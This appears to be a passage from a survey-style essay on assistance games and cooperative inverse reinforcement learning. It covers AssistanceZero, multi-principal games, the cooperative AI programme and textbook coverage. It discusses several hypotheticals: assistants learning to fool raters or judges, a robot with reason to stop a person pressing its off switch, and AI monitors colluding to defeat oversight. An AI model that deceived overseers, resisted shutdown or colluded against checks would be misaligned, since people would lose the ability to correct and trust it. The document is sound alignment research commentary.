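An assistant that has to work out what its partner wants faces a much larger calculation than the cooking agents, which were given the value of a soup. For years researchers could do this calculation only for toy problems. According to *AssistanceZero*, earlier assistance games had about ten possible goals or fewer, small two-dimensional grids, and tasks such as collecting lemons or gemstones. The game in that paper has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

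### Why exact solutions are hard

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) measured how hard assistance games are to solve, using a simple kitchen task. At each step, the person and the robot each prepare one unit of an ingredient or do nothing. Both get a reward of 1 if they make the recipe the person had in mind, and 0 otherwise.

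With two ingredients, each player has three options. In the usual reduction of CIRL to a POMDP, each choice pairs a robot action with a rule that gives the person's action for each recipe. There are 3² × 3 = 27 such pairs at each step for two recipes, 81 for three and 243 for four. An exact solver took 4.4 seconds with two recipes and more than six minutes with three. With four, it ran out of memory on a computer with 16 gigabytes.

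Even without the rules for the person, the robot would still have to plan for every belief it might form. Exact planning in POMDPs is PSPACE-complete, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows. The reduction also assumes that the person never makes mistakes and agreed on a code with the robot beforehand.

### Acting to inform

The person's best action depends on what the robot believes, so the robot has to consider what the person thinks it believes, and so on without end. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) drew on research on teaching for a way that people might already avoid this regress. A good teacher chooses examples based on what the pupil will conclude from them. The pupil knows this, and so learns more from the examples than they literally show. Fisac and colleagues call the teacher's behaviour pedagogic and the pupil's interpretation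 pragmatic. In their model, the person is the teacher and the robot is the pupil.

The person chooses an action a_H with probability

P(a_H | θ) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ))

This is the usual model of a fairly reliable person, except that the value Q now depends on b, the robot's belief. An action can score well because it gets the cooking done or because it leaves the robot better informed. The robot uses the same probabilities to update its belief by Bayes' rule, and the value of an action depends in turn on how the robot will interpret it. Fisac and colleagues therefore solve for the action probabilities and the belief updates together, working backwards from the last step.

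In one example, the person wants soup but the robot starts out believing they want salad. On the second turn, the person does nothing. A robot using ordinary IRL learns too little from this and fails to make the soup. Given the same actions from the person, the pragmatic robot infers that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach, so it helps with the soup.

Fisac and colleagues then simulated games with four recipes. The table shows how often the team cooked the right one.

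| How reliably the person chooses | Ordinary IRL | Pedagogic person and pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly | 71% | 100% |

The gain is large unless the person acts almost at random. But the people were simulated by programs that followed the model, so the robot's assumptions about them were correct.

An assistance game may also have more than one solution. If a person can press a red or a blue button to ask for a red or a blue object, "red means blue" works as well as "red means red", provided both players use it. People usually settle on "red means red", but nothing in the equations makes a robot do so. Agents in the cooking games had the same problem when they invented private signals.

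### A shortcut through the person's choices

Malik and colleagues found a way to avoid listing rules for the person. A robot's plan has the form "prepare meat now, then add bread if the person adds bread, or tomatoes if they add tomatoes". Once the solver is considering a particular plan, it knows how the robot would respond to each of the person's actions. The person knows θ, so the solver can calculate which action would be best for them and ignore the rest:

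value of a plan for θ = reward now + γ × max over a_H of (value for θ of what the plan does after a_H)

This kind of calculation, which works out the value of a plan from the values of its later steps, is called a Bellman update. Malik and colleagues proved that their version still finds the best policy. When the human and the robot each have three actions and θ has ten possible values, it reduces the number of combinations to consider at each step from 177,147 to 3.

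| Recipes | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | Out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | Out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

They also added the shortcut to approximate solvers, which could then handle a kitchen task with about 10¹⁰ states. The method still works if the person isn't perfectly rational, as long as their choices depend on the actions' long-run values. The solver then replaces the maximum with an average over the person's likely actions.

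Solving larger games let Malik and colleagues examine the solutions. In one game, the person wants either a sandwich (two units of bread and one of meat) or soup (one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes), and the robot starts with the meat. A person who wants soup prepares tomatoes. A person who wants a sandwich does nothing, even though bread would be useful, because soup also contains bread and preparing it might confuse the robot. The robot infers from the pause that the person wants a sandwich, and makes it.

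This is an efficient code, but a person may also pause for unrelated reasons, such as a phone call. In tests with four recipes, the simulated person and the robot succeeded more than 90% of the time when the person taught in this way. When the person ignored the robot's need to learn, the success rate fell to about 70% if they were rational and about 40% if they weren't. Malik and colleagues reported encouraging signs that real people teach robots, but they called the pilot study very preliminary.

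People may not know what they want. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a robot that helps someone choose repeatedly between options whose rewards that person is still discovering. This drops CIRL's assumption that the person knows θ from the start, so their early choices are weak evidence of what they will like.

### Learning and acting at the same time

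Many systems first learn a reward from human feedback, then act to maximise it. In 2020, Rohin Shah and colleagues compared this two-stage approach, called reward learning, with assistance. In one of their kitchen examples, a robot has to bake a pie but doesn't know whether the person wants apple, blueberry or cherry filling, and it can't ask yet because the person is busy elsewhere. An assistive robot makes the dough, which every pie needs, and leaves the filling until it can ask.

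Suppose the right pie is worth 9, a wrong one is worth 0, and waiting for an answer loses 1. If the robot has to settle on a reward now, all three fillings look equally good, and a guess is worth 3 on average. Making the dough and waiting is worth 8. To find this plan, the robot has to consider that it will know more later, which it can't do if it stops learning before it starts acting.

Shah and colleagues also showed that once the designer fixes a model of the person's behavior, finding the best assistant is a POMDP with one decision-maker. This makes the problem much easier to tackle with machine learning. But the person becomes part of the environment, as in the older hidden-goal models, and teaches the assistant only to the extent that the designer built teaching into the model.

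### The case against training on ratings

Most chatbots learn to be helpful through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare or rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and training then pushes the first model towards answers with high predicted ratings.

In *AssistanceZero*, Cassidy Laidlaw and seven colleagues, including Russell and Dragan, argue that training a model on human ratings rewards the wrong things. Raters can be fooled, so a model can earn a high rating by making a bad answer look good. Raters also usually judge one answer at a time. A clarifying question doesn't solve the user's problem immediately, so the model has little reason to ask one, or to hedge, when a request is ambiguous. They also criticize programming tools that predict what the user will type next, since a good assistant would do something that complements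 the user's work.

In an assistance game, the reward depends on θ and not on whether the person is pleased. Fooling the person therefore brings no reward in itself, and asking a question can lead to reward several turns later. Laidlaw and colleagues say that assistance games remove the incentive for deception, but this is too strong as a general claim, because Emmons and colleagues had already found assistance games in which a machine with the right goals does best by hiding information. The argument also needs someone to calculate the true reward during training. A game designer can do that, but nobody can for most of what people want from a chatbot, which is why ratings are popular there.

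### AssistanceZero

To test assistance games on a larger problem, Laidlaw and colleagues created one in Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. Only the person sees the transparent blueprint of the house that the person and the assistant are building. The building area is 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and each position can be empty or hold one of nine kinds of block. Both players receive +1 for each correct change and −1 for each incorrect one. People had designed the houses in an earlier study, and the houses used for testing never appeared in training.

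The first attempt used PPO, a standard algorithm that learns by trial and error. The trained assistant could easily build a house it was shown, but when the blueprint was hidden, it learned to do almost nothing because nearly every block it placed early in training was wrong. The shared reward also depended on the person's actions, which made it hard to tell what the assistant had contributed.

Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant only for the blocks it placed itself, and then also adding a separate training signal for correct blocks. The best version built 7% of the house. The first change removes the shared reward that the safety argument depends on, and they warn that it could be dangerous because the assistant may gain by stopping the person from working so that it can do the work itself.

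Their solution extends AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, which chooses moves by simulating many possible continuations. AlphaZero knows the rules and what counts as winning. An assistant doesn't know what the person will do next or which house they want, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a neural network to predict both. The search repeats these steps:

1. It picks an action for the assistant, favouring actions that have done well so far, that the network recommends, or that it has seldom tried.
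2. It draws a likely action for the person from the network's predictions.
3. It estimates the reward by averaging over the houses the person might want.
4. When it reaches a situation it hasn't simulated before, the network estimates how well things will go from there, and the search uses that estimate to update the value of the earlier actions.

The average in step 3 is

estimated reward = Σ R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) × p(θ | what has happened so far), summed over every θ

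The network gives a probability for each kind of block at each position, so it doesn't need to list 10⁴⁰⁰ houses. If it gives stone a 70% chance at some spot, placing stone there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4. At 40%, placing stone is worth −0.2, and the assistant does better to leave the spot alone until the person's building makes it clearer what belongs there. The assistant can do some jobs, such as digging out the foundation, while knowing very little about the house.

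In tests with an imitation human, this assistant built 27% of the house and cut the human's block changes from 200 to 158. It did just as well when the network chose actions directly, without search, after training, so most of the benefit of search comes from using it to train the network.

The empowerment methods of Du and colleagues and *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* avoid inferring goals because inference is difficult when there are many goals or the setting is complex. The Minecraft result shows that inference can still work with a very large number of goals if they have a regular structure, as houses do. It doesn't help with goals outside the set the network trained on.

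### Which model of people?

The assistant needs a simulated person to train with, and Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight. Two were trained to build as efficiently as possible. They finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, compared with 25% for real people, and predicted real people's actions very poorly. Models trained to imitate people, using 18 recorded games by five players, predicted actions well, but their small errors accumulated. The best of them finished only 71% of a house in 20 minutes, compared with 95% for real people.

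piKL, a method that looks for good actions but stays close to recorded human behaviour, matched people's actions and speed reasonably well and produced the best assistants. Assistants trained with the efficient builders did worst, although one of those builders approximated the exp(βQ) model that much of the theory uses. CIRL's mathematics is neatest when the person is nearly rational, but a useful assistant needed a model based on recordings of real people.

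### The human study

Laidlaw and colleagues compared their assistant with one trained to copy examples, a method called supervised learning. The second assistant first learned to predict an imitation human's moves over 10,000 games, then learned to copy an expert human assistant. Companies train chatbots in a similar way before the rating stage.

Sixteen people then built a house five times each. After a practice round, they built it alone, with each AI assistant, and with an experienced human player, Micah Carroll, who had led the 2019 Overcooked study. The order varied, and participants were not told who or what was helping them.

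| Assistant | Human's block changes, in simulation | Share built by the assistant, in simulation | Helpfulness out of 5, rated by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | – |
| Supervised | 241 | 3% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% | 3.1 |
| Human expert | – | – | 4.0 |

People also needed significantly fewer block changes with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When it had built the walls one block too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. A robot arm that learns from a push does something similar, but AssistanceZero's designers didn't write a rule for interpreting corrections.

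This is good evidence that assistance games can work with complicated goals and real people. It is much weaker evidence against RLHF, which the study left out because, as Laidlaw and colleagues explain, raters would struggle to compare single moves, such as a step left and a step up. The supervised assistant was also at a disadvantage, since it had only nine recorded games of expert help to copy, while AssistanceZero could practise without limit in a simulator that had access to the blueprint. No assistant in the study could ask questions or lie, so the results don't bear on the argument about questions and deception.

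### Assistance games in language

Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues brought language into a small assistance game in 2024. Their assistant, which solved the puzzles with doors and keys, treats an instruction as one more action by the person. For each plan the person might have, a language model estimates how likely they would be to say those words. The assistant then uses Bayes' rule to combine the words with the person's movements, and the rest of the calculation works like the earlier robots' inference. If someone says "get the key" while walking towards a blue door, the assistant can infer which key they mean.

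Laidlaw and colleagues' more ambitious proposal is to train the language model itself in an assistance game. Messages would be the actions, and θ would be a written description of a task. One language model would play a user with that task, and another would read the description and judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. For programming, θ could be a set of tests that the finished code must pass, some of them hidden from the user. The assistant would then earn reward by fixing bugs the user hadn't noticed.

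Such training might well lead an assistant to ask more questions and give fewer answers that only look right. The assistant could still learn to fool the judge, though Laidlaw and colleagues think this is less likely if the judge is as capable as the assistant and knows the task. Every θ would also have been written down by a person or a model, whereas the original worry was about goals that people can't fully specify.

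In later work with language models, Ellis and colleagues developed a programming assistant that tries to leave the user with useful choices instead of inferring a goal. A review of AI safety lists this work under *Assistance games, assistive agents*.

### A guarantee of 63%

AssistanceZero has no proof that it will find a good policy. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Nivasini Ananthakrishnan and colleagues (July 2026), gives the first efficient learning algorithms with such a proof, but for a simpler game that the players repeat many times. In each round, the person sees the current θ and acts, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1.

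Even this game has a huge number of possible policies. With ten values of θ and five actions each, there are 5¹⁵, or about 30 billion, pairs of policies. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure success by assistance regret:

regret = α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies) − (total reward the players got)

The algorithms work for α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. Over T rounds, the regret grows no faster than about T^(3/4), so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. If the best pair would have earned 0.9 per round, the players eventually average at least about 0.57. Halving the remaining shortfall can take 16 times as many rounds, or about four times as many if the players share a code from the start.

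The number 1 − 1/e comes from diminishing returns. The assistant's policy is like a vending machine that gives one drink for each button, and the person presses the button whose drink is closest to what they want. Adding a button never hurts, but it helps less when the existing ones already serve most tastes. For problems with this structure, fast algorithms can guarantee a fraction 1 − 1/e of the best possible value. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction here unless RP = NP, which most complexity theorists think is false. RP = NP would mean that fast randomised algorithms could solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

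This limit applies to the worst case, and particular games may be much easier. The guarantee has more important limits. It assumes that the assistant learns the reward after each round, which gives it reliable feedback on how well it helped. A CIRL robot never learns the reward. The person must also follow an algorithm that changes their behaviour rarely enough for the assistant to keep up. Preferences can change from round to round, but not in response to what the assistant does, and a real assistant might well influence what people want. The guarantee also covers only the total over all rounds, so it allows an occasional very bad round.

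### One round, and what "corrigible" means

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, by Elle Lazarski and Jaime Fisac, also appeared in July 2026. It identifies games in which a single action by the person can establish what they want. In the example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes from blocks, and two blocks are already stacked. The wide shape needs two more blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The person places a block, and then the robot places one.

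Suppose the robot starts with a 20% probability that the person wants the wide shape. A robot using ordinary IRL assumes that someone who wants the wide shape always builds at the side, and that someone who wants the tall one is equally likely to start at the side or on top. If the person builds at the side, the probability of "wide" rises to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3

The robot still assigns "tall" a higher probability, so it puts its block on top. If the person starts on top instead, the robot builds at the side. Both choices produce the tall shape, so the person cannot get the wide one. This happens whenever the starting probability of "wide" is below 1/3, however rational the robot assumes the person is.

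Lazarski and Fisac call this robot incorrigible. They call a robot corrigible if a person can, through their own actions, direct it to any goal on its list, whatever it believed at first. This is narrower than the usual meaning of corrigibility, which includes accepting shutdown. The incorrigible robot can't infer the goal from the person's actions, but it isn't resisting them.

The solution adds one round of reasoning about the other player. The person predicts how the ordinary robot would respond, assuming its choices are slightly random. In the example, someone who wants the tall shape starts on top, because they expect a reward of 1.76 from doing so and 1.32 from starting at the side, where the block might mislead the robot. A pragmatic robot accounts for this and interprets a block at the side as "wide". It then finishes the right shape every time, so further rounds of reasoning can't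 improve the result.

This works when every goal has its own action and using that action as a signal loses nothing. The algorithm first checks for both conditions, and its running time grows only in proportion to the number of goals and the number of actions each player has. But the conditions rule out any game with more goals than human actions. That excludes the Minecraft game, which has more than 20,000 actions but far more goals, at 10⁴⁰⁰.

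The pragmatic robot also depends on the person knowing the code. Suppose people in the example don't think about the robot, and those who want the tall shape start at the side half the time. The ordinary robot always builds the tall shape and is right 80% of the time. The pragmatic robot is right only 60% of the time, because it misreads half of the people who want the tall shape. Lazarski and Fisac acknowledge that other alignment researchers have raised this kind of objection, but reply that a pragmatic robot is more responsive to people even when its model of them is wrong, and so gives them more control over the result. That is a good reason to prefer it where people can learn how it works, but someone who uses it once may be better off with the ordinary robot.

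### Who did this work, and why

Most of the researchers who developed these algorithms were close to the original project. Every paper here that offers a new method for solving the game, except the one by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, has Russell, Dragan, Hadfield-Menell or Fisac as an author. These researchers also state the safety purpose more often than the roboticists who borrowed the model for household chores.

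Fisac and colleagues link the short-term and long-term problems, and expect that robots that understand their users better will help solve value alignment in general. CHAI and the research offices of the US Navy and Air Force funded that work. Malik and colleagues cite Bostrom and warn that the harm from a wrong objective tends to grow with a machine's capabilities. Laidlaw and colleagues mostly argue that assistance games would make better assistants, but their impact statement cites Russell's view that the games could form the core of a solution to controlling superintelligent AI. Lazarski and Fisac call corrigibility a requirement for long-term safety. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues present their problem as one of coordination between players with different information, although a gift to CHAI from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) helped fund the work.

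None of the test games has an off switch. In Minecraft, the person can break any block the assistant places, but the assistant can put it back.

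## What place did it get in the cooperative AI programme?

The assistance games covered so far have one person and one machine with the same goal. But people often want different things, and an assistant that serves its owner perfectly can still cause trouble for other people. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), written mostly by researchers at DeepMind, proposed a research programme on problems of this kind. It defined cooperative AI as research that helps individuals, whether people or machines, find ways to improve their joint welfare.

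### Four capabilities

Dafoe and colleagues divided the programme into four capabilities, which they illustrated with self-driving cars:

- *Understanding* what others believe, want and can do. For example, a car should be able to tell whether a pedestrian looking at a phone has noticed it.
- *Communication*. The car should know that a police officer's wave means "go through the junction".
- *Commitment*, or making promises that others can rely on. A driver may let another car into the lane only if that car is sure to keep moving across.
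- *Institutions*, which range from informal norms to laws. A city might charge drivers for using busy roads.

Dafoe and colleagues place assistance games under "understanding", in a short passage on how machines learn preferences. They cite the CIRL paper as an example of learning from someone who wants to help the learner and may become a better teacher.

They gave assistance games so little space because they distinguished two kinds of coordination. "Vertical" coordination is between a person and a machine that should serve that person. "Horizontal" coordination is between several people or groups whose preferences all count. Alignment is a vertical problem, and they put it "largely outside" their programme, which takes each agent's basic preferences as given, though they described it as a complement to cooperative AI.

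An assistance game falls partly on each side of this line. Its definition assumes alignment by making the person's reward the machine's objective, but the machine still has to learn what that reward is, which is a problem of understanding. The programme was interested in the learning and left others to work out how to build a machine with that objective.

Dafoe and others restated the programme in a 2021 comment in *Nature*. According to Rohin Shah's summary, it covered cooperation between AI systems, between AI systems and people, and between people with AI's help, as in machine translation. Shah called assistance games "a central example" of the second kind. He thought all three could reduce existential risk, and that better cooperation with people should make a system easier to align. He was most optimistic about AI that helps people cooperate, because he thought it had the most room for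 improvement and could also help with dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics.

### Shared interests and mixed motives

In a game of pure common interest, whatever is better for one player is better for the other. Assistance games fit this definition because both players receive the same reward. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests overlap only partly. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example. In Dafoe and colleagues' version, both players get 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 1.5 and the other gets −0.5. Each player gains 0.5 by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 0.

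Now suppose each player has an assistant that knows exactly what its owner wants. Both assistants defect, and the result is the same. Better inference can't help because neither assistant is uncertain about anything. A binding promise to cooperate if the other side does would solve the problem, which is why the programme includes commitment and institutions.

Mixed motives also make communication harder. The person in the paperclip game had no reason to mislead the robot, so the robot could take the person's actions as honest signals. Players with conflicting interests may gain by lying, making threats or pretending not to understand.

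Dafoe and colleagues argued that AI researchers had paid too much attention to games of pure conflict, such as chess and Go. Using keywords as a rough guide, they estimated that 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine learning papers were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics. They wanted more research on both common-interest and mixed-motive games, but they considered horizontal problems the core of the programme.

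Shared interests don't guarantee success either. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained one language model on American driving rules, under which cars move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on what they describe as Indian rules, under which cars move left. When the two models drove together in simulation, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs. Models without this training failed in 2 of 40.

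Hammond and colleagues expect failures of this kind to become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. But conflict could get worse, because a more capable agent is also better at pursuing its own side's interests. So one reason to concentrate on mixed motives is concern about what happens when machines become much more capable, which was also the concern behind the off-switch game.

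### One robot, several people

Hadfield-Menell and Russell, two of the researchers behind CIRL, had already started to study conflicting interests. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang, Hadfield-Menell and Russell, 2020) gives one robot several people to serve, each with a private reward. The robot tries to maximise a combination of these rewards, such as their sum or the reward of whoever is worst off.

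The robot's objective is no longer the same as any one person's, so people can gain by exaggerating. Suppose a cleaning robot watches two people and copies the average time they spend cleaning the kitchen. Ana wants it to spend 10 minutes there, and Ben demonstrates 4. If Ana honestly demonstrates 10, the robot spends 7 minutes, but if she demonstrates 16, it spends the 10 she wants.

Fickinger and colleagues used the same calculation, 2 × 10 − 4 = 16, in a program that searches for misleading demonstrations. They tested it against a standard IRL method on a small grid with two simulated people. An honest demonstration worked best when the two people's goals overlapped, but when one of them cared only about something that didn't matter to the other, the program found a dishonest demonstration that worked better. A robot that treated that demonstration as a sincere attempt to teach would learn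 the wrong reward.

A better way of combining the demonstrations can't remove the problem completely. Fickinger and colleagues show this by applying a theorem about voting that Allan Gibbard proved in 1973. They consider cases where people care much more about what the robot does afterwards than about the demonstrations themselves. In these cases, a designer may want a rule that gives each person one strategy that is best whatever the others do. If the rule doesn't use chance, it must either limit the robot to two possible outcomes or let one person decide. A second theorem by Gibbard covers rules that use chance. These must be random mixtures of rules that are nearly as restrictive, such as drawing a name and letting that person choose.

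These theorems show that no reasonable rule can eliminate every situation in which someone would benefit from trying to outguess the others, but they don't predict that people will lie.

### Making lies expensive

Fickinger and colleagues found a partial solution in what they call a "bandit apprentice" game. (A bandit, named after the slot machine, is a problem in which someone chooses repeatedly between options with different rewards.) People first control the robot themselves and get the results of their own choices, and then the robot chooses for everybody. They have less reason to be dishonest in a demonstration than in a vote, because a dishonest demonstration gets them something they don't want.

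Suppose a robot will choose one lunch for three people. Ana values soup at 0.5, curry at 0.4 and salad at 0.1. Ben picks curry and Cem picks salad. The robot goes with the most popular choice and breaks ties by drawing lots. If Ana picks soup, there is a three-way tie, worth an average of 0.33 to her. If she picks curry, it wins, which is worth 0.4 to her.

| What Ana does | Her own lunch during the demonstration | The robot's choice, on average | Total |
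|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for soup | – | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Votes for curry | – | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Demonstrates soup | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| Demonstrates curry | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

Ana does better by lying in a vote, but not in a demonstration. Fickinger and colleagues proved that, with three people and three options, anyone who could gain from a dishonest demonstration could also gain from a dishonest vote, but not the reverse. If every way of dividing Ana's values is equally likely, lying could help her in a third of cases when she votes and in a ninth when she demonstrates. (Their theorem gives one-ninth as the share of cases that demonstrating removes, but in this calculation it is the share that remains.)

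Longer demonstrations make lying less attractive. Suppose Ana chooses her own lunch more than ten times before the robot makes its single choice. If she lies more than half the time, she gives up at least 0.1 on each of more than five lunches. That adds up to more than 0.5, the most the robot's choice could be worth to her.

However, a useful robot would usually act far more often than people demonstrate. If it chose ten lunches after a single demonstration, Ana would get 0.5 + 3.33 = 3.83 by being honest and 0.4 + 4 = 4.4 by lying. By the same argument, it would then take more than 100 demonstrations to make frequent lying pointless. An AI system that learns from a few examples and then acts for years is much closer to the case covered by Gibbard's theorem.

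Even if people are completely honest, the robot may not learn enough from them. Suppose Ana and Ben each value soup at 0.51 and curry at 0.49, while Cem values curry at 1 and soup at 0. All three demonstrate their favourite, and the robot picks soup by two to one, although soup is worth 1.02 to the group and curry is worth 1.98. The robot repeats this mistake at every meal because nobody's behaviour shows how strongly they feel, which it would not need to know if it served only one person.

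Fickinger and colleagues designed a method for learning more than people's favourites. The robot carries out a person's choice only if that person hasn't made it before, so people have a reason to choose options in order of preference, which gives the robot their rankings. This limits how far the result can fall short of the best possible total, but the limit weakens as the number of options grows.

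The paper doesn't include an off switch, and adding one would raise a further problem. Suppose an action is worth 6 to Ana, 6 to Ben and −5 to Cem, and Cem can press the switch. The action is worth 7 in total, so a robot that maximises the total has a reason to stop Cem from pressing the switch. In the original game, the robot defers because it is trying to achieve exactly what the person with the switch wants. When several people want different things, somebody first has to decide whose veto counts.

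### What the foundation will fund

Dafoe and his co-author Thore Graepel are trustees of the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity backed by a $15 million commitment from Macroscopic Ventures. It aims to support research that improves the "cooperative intelligence of advanced AI for the benefit of all".

One-person assistance has almost no place in the programme's funding. The Cooperative AI Foundation states in *Research Grants 2025* (2025) that it will "generally not consider work on aligning one artificial agent to one principal", where the principal is the person the agent serves. It is also much less likely to rate work on fully cooperative settings as high-impact, because it believes the most important failures occur when agents have different objectives. A proposal to extend CIRL would therefore probably fail, while one on assistance games with several people would be eligible. The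 foundation also prefers work with very large-scale benefits to narrow applications, and its example of a narrow application is coordination between self-driving cars, which were the first illustration in the 2020 agenda.

In their report for the foundation, Hammond and colleagues set out to identify risks that are new, or much harder to deal with, when many advanced AI agents interact. They group the failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and leave out any risk that would arise in much the same way with a single system, including alignment. They cite the CIRL paper as an example of the single-system research that makes up most of AI safety. In their chapter on ethics, they cite the paper by Fickinger and colleagues and call a single agent acting for several people a partial solution. Such an agent would avoid conflict between rival assistants, but the lunch example shows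 how people can still compete by misleading the agent they share.

In June 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation announced a larger fund, the *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and the British research agency ARIA. It funds research on understanding and controlling the risks from large numbers of interacting agents that belong to different actors. It offers grants of up to $1 million, and its stated premise is that making individual models safe and aligned is not enough.

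### Did the safety purpose survive?

Safety is much more prominent in cooperative AI than in most of the robotics papers. Hammond and colleagues discuss loss of control and argue, as Andrew Critch has, that alignment is not enough to prevent catastrophic outcomes. They also discuss the control of individual systems, because many proposals for overseeing an advanced AI use a second AI to check it, which fails if the two collude. The safety purpose therefore moved from one machine's relationship with its owner to conflict and coordination among many agents.

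When assistance games entered the cooperative AI programme, the off-switch argument did not come with them. Hammond and colleagues discuss, for instance, human control over autonomous weapons and automatic mechanisms that halt trading when prices move too sharply. But these restrictions are imposed from outside and don't depend on a machine having its own reason to accept being stopped.

This division of labour is sensible as long as other researchers solve the one-person problem, which Hammond and colleagues say is far from solved. If it stays unsolved, agents that are good at cooperating could make matters worse, since a misaligned system could also use its understanding of people to deceive them, or its ability to make commitments to threaten them. The foundation recognises this danger and says it wants to favour skills that help cooperation more than coercion.

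Dafoe and colleagues were fairly optimistic that such harms would cancel out. They compared coercive skills to chess training, which doesn't change the balance between two players if both improve. The comparison is plausible for rivals with similar AI systems, but much less reassuring for a person facing a machine, because only the machine gets the training.

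## What do students learn about assistance games?

Most students of AI probably never read a research paper on assistance games. If they come across the idea, it is in a lecture or a textbook, and the textbook is likely to be *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. The book first appeared in 1995, and its fourth edition came out in April 2020, four years after Russell and his colleagues proposed CIRL.

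### What changed in the fourth edition

The third edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook, from 2009, mentioned existential risk mainly as something other people had written about. In the first chapter of the fourth edition, they make the argument themselves, criticising what they call the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a complete and fixed objective. This works for chess, where the rules define winning, but it works badly for a self-driving car, because a car whose only goal was safety would never leave the garage. Somebody has to decide how much risk a journey is worth, how much the car may annoy other drivers and how gently it should brake, and they think these questions are hard to answer in advance.

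If a machine in a laboratory has the wrong objective, engineers can reset it and try again. Russell and Norvig argue that they can't do this once capable systems are deployed in the world, and that the more intelligent the system is, the more harm a wrong objective causes. A chess program that could reason about more than the board might blackmail its opponent or take over other computers to think faster. They then describe the "gorilla problem": gorillas have almost no control over their future because a related species became more intelligent, and people could end up in the same position with machines.

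The textbook proposes a machine that pursues people's objectives but is uncertain exactly what they are. The first chapter refers readers to later chapters for the off-switch result, assistance games and inverse reinforcement learning. It also points to a discussion of two difficulties. People's choices reflect their preferences only in a complicated way, and people may not have consistent preferences, either individually or as a group. The textbook therefore keeps all four features of the safety argument, which very few of the robotics papers do.

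Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence* gives assistance games little space. The 2021 Global Edition has more than 1,000 pages, and its table of contents shows about four for "Unknown Preferences" and seven for "Humans and Robots". Assistance games have no heading there. They come under multiagent decision making, which is chapter 18 in the American edition and chapter 17 in the Global one. The publisher's list of new features for the Global Edition includes robots that interact with humans, and puts "safe AI" after privacy, fairness and the future of work, but it doesn't mention assistance games.

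Russell and Norvig admit that almost all the technical material in their textbook still belongs to the standard model, because almost all AI research does. Students therefore spend most of the book learning to use the standard model, after reading in chapter 1 that it is probably wrong in the long run.

### The hotel room and the exercises

In the textbook's off-switch example, a robot named Robbie can book an expensive hotel room for a busy woman named Harriet or ask her first. (Neth's story of Rob and Alice is a version of this example.) Asking is better unless Robbie is certain that Harriet would approve. Russell and Norvig generalize this in chapter 1, writing that a machine has a positive incentive to let people switch it off "if and only if it is uncertain about the human objective".

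This is too strong as a claim about machines in general, because uncertainty is neither sufficient nor necessary for a machine to defer to its owner. Robbie may not know whether the room is worth 10 or 90 to Harriet and still have no reason to ask, because she wants it either way. Even if he doubts that she wants it, he may do better to book without asking if she often answers wrongly. A machine can also have a reason to accept shutdown without being uncertain, such as knowing that its owner wants it off. The result holds in the small game that Russell and Norvig analyse, but a student who remembers only the sentence in chapter 1 will think that uncertainty is both necessary and sufficient for a safe machine.

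The exercises do little to correct this. Russell and Norvig moved them from the book to a website, but the collection in AIMA Exercises' *Artificial Intelligence* (2021) follows the third edition's chapters and has none on multiagent decisions. Another site has a page of Russell and Norvig's exercises, *Chapter 18*, titled "Multiagent Decision Making", but its first question is about how an infant learns to speak. Someone seems to have put the questions from the old chapter 18, on learning from examples, under the new chapter's title.

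Russell and Norvig's textbook seems to have no fifth edition. Pearson's July 2024 release (Russell and Norvig, 2024) is still the fourth, and MIT assigned the fourth in spring 2026.

By late 2023 the book's website listed 1,549 schools that had adopted it. The list already had over 1,000 schools before the fourth edition, so most of them didn't choose the book for its view of uncertain objectives. The number also doesn't show which edition a course uses or which chapters anyone reads.

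### The same idea for the general reader

Russell had already made the case to the public in *Human Compatible* (2019). The book proposes three principles for beneficial machines:

1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At first, the machine isn't sure what people prefer.
3. Whatever it learns about their preferences comes, in the end, from how they behave.

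Russell meant these principles as guidance for developers, not as rules to program into a machine. "Preferences" covers everything a person might care about, however far in the future. The machine must give some probability, however small, to every logically possible preference.

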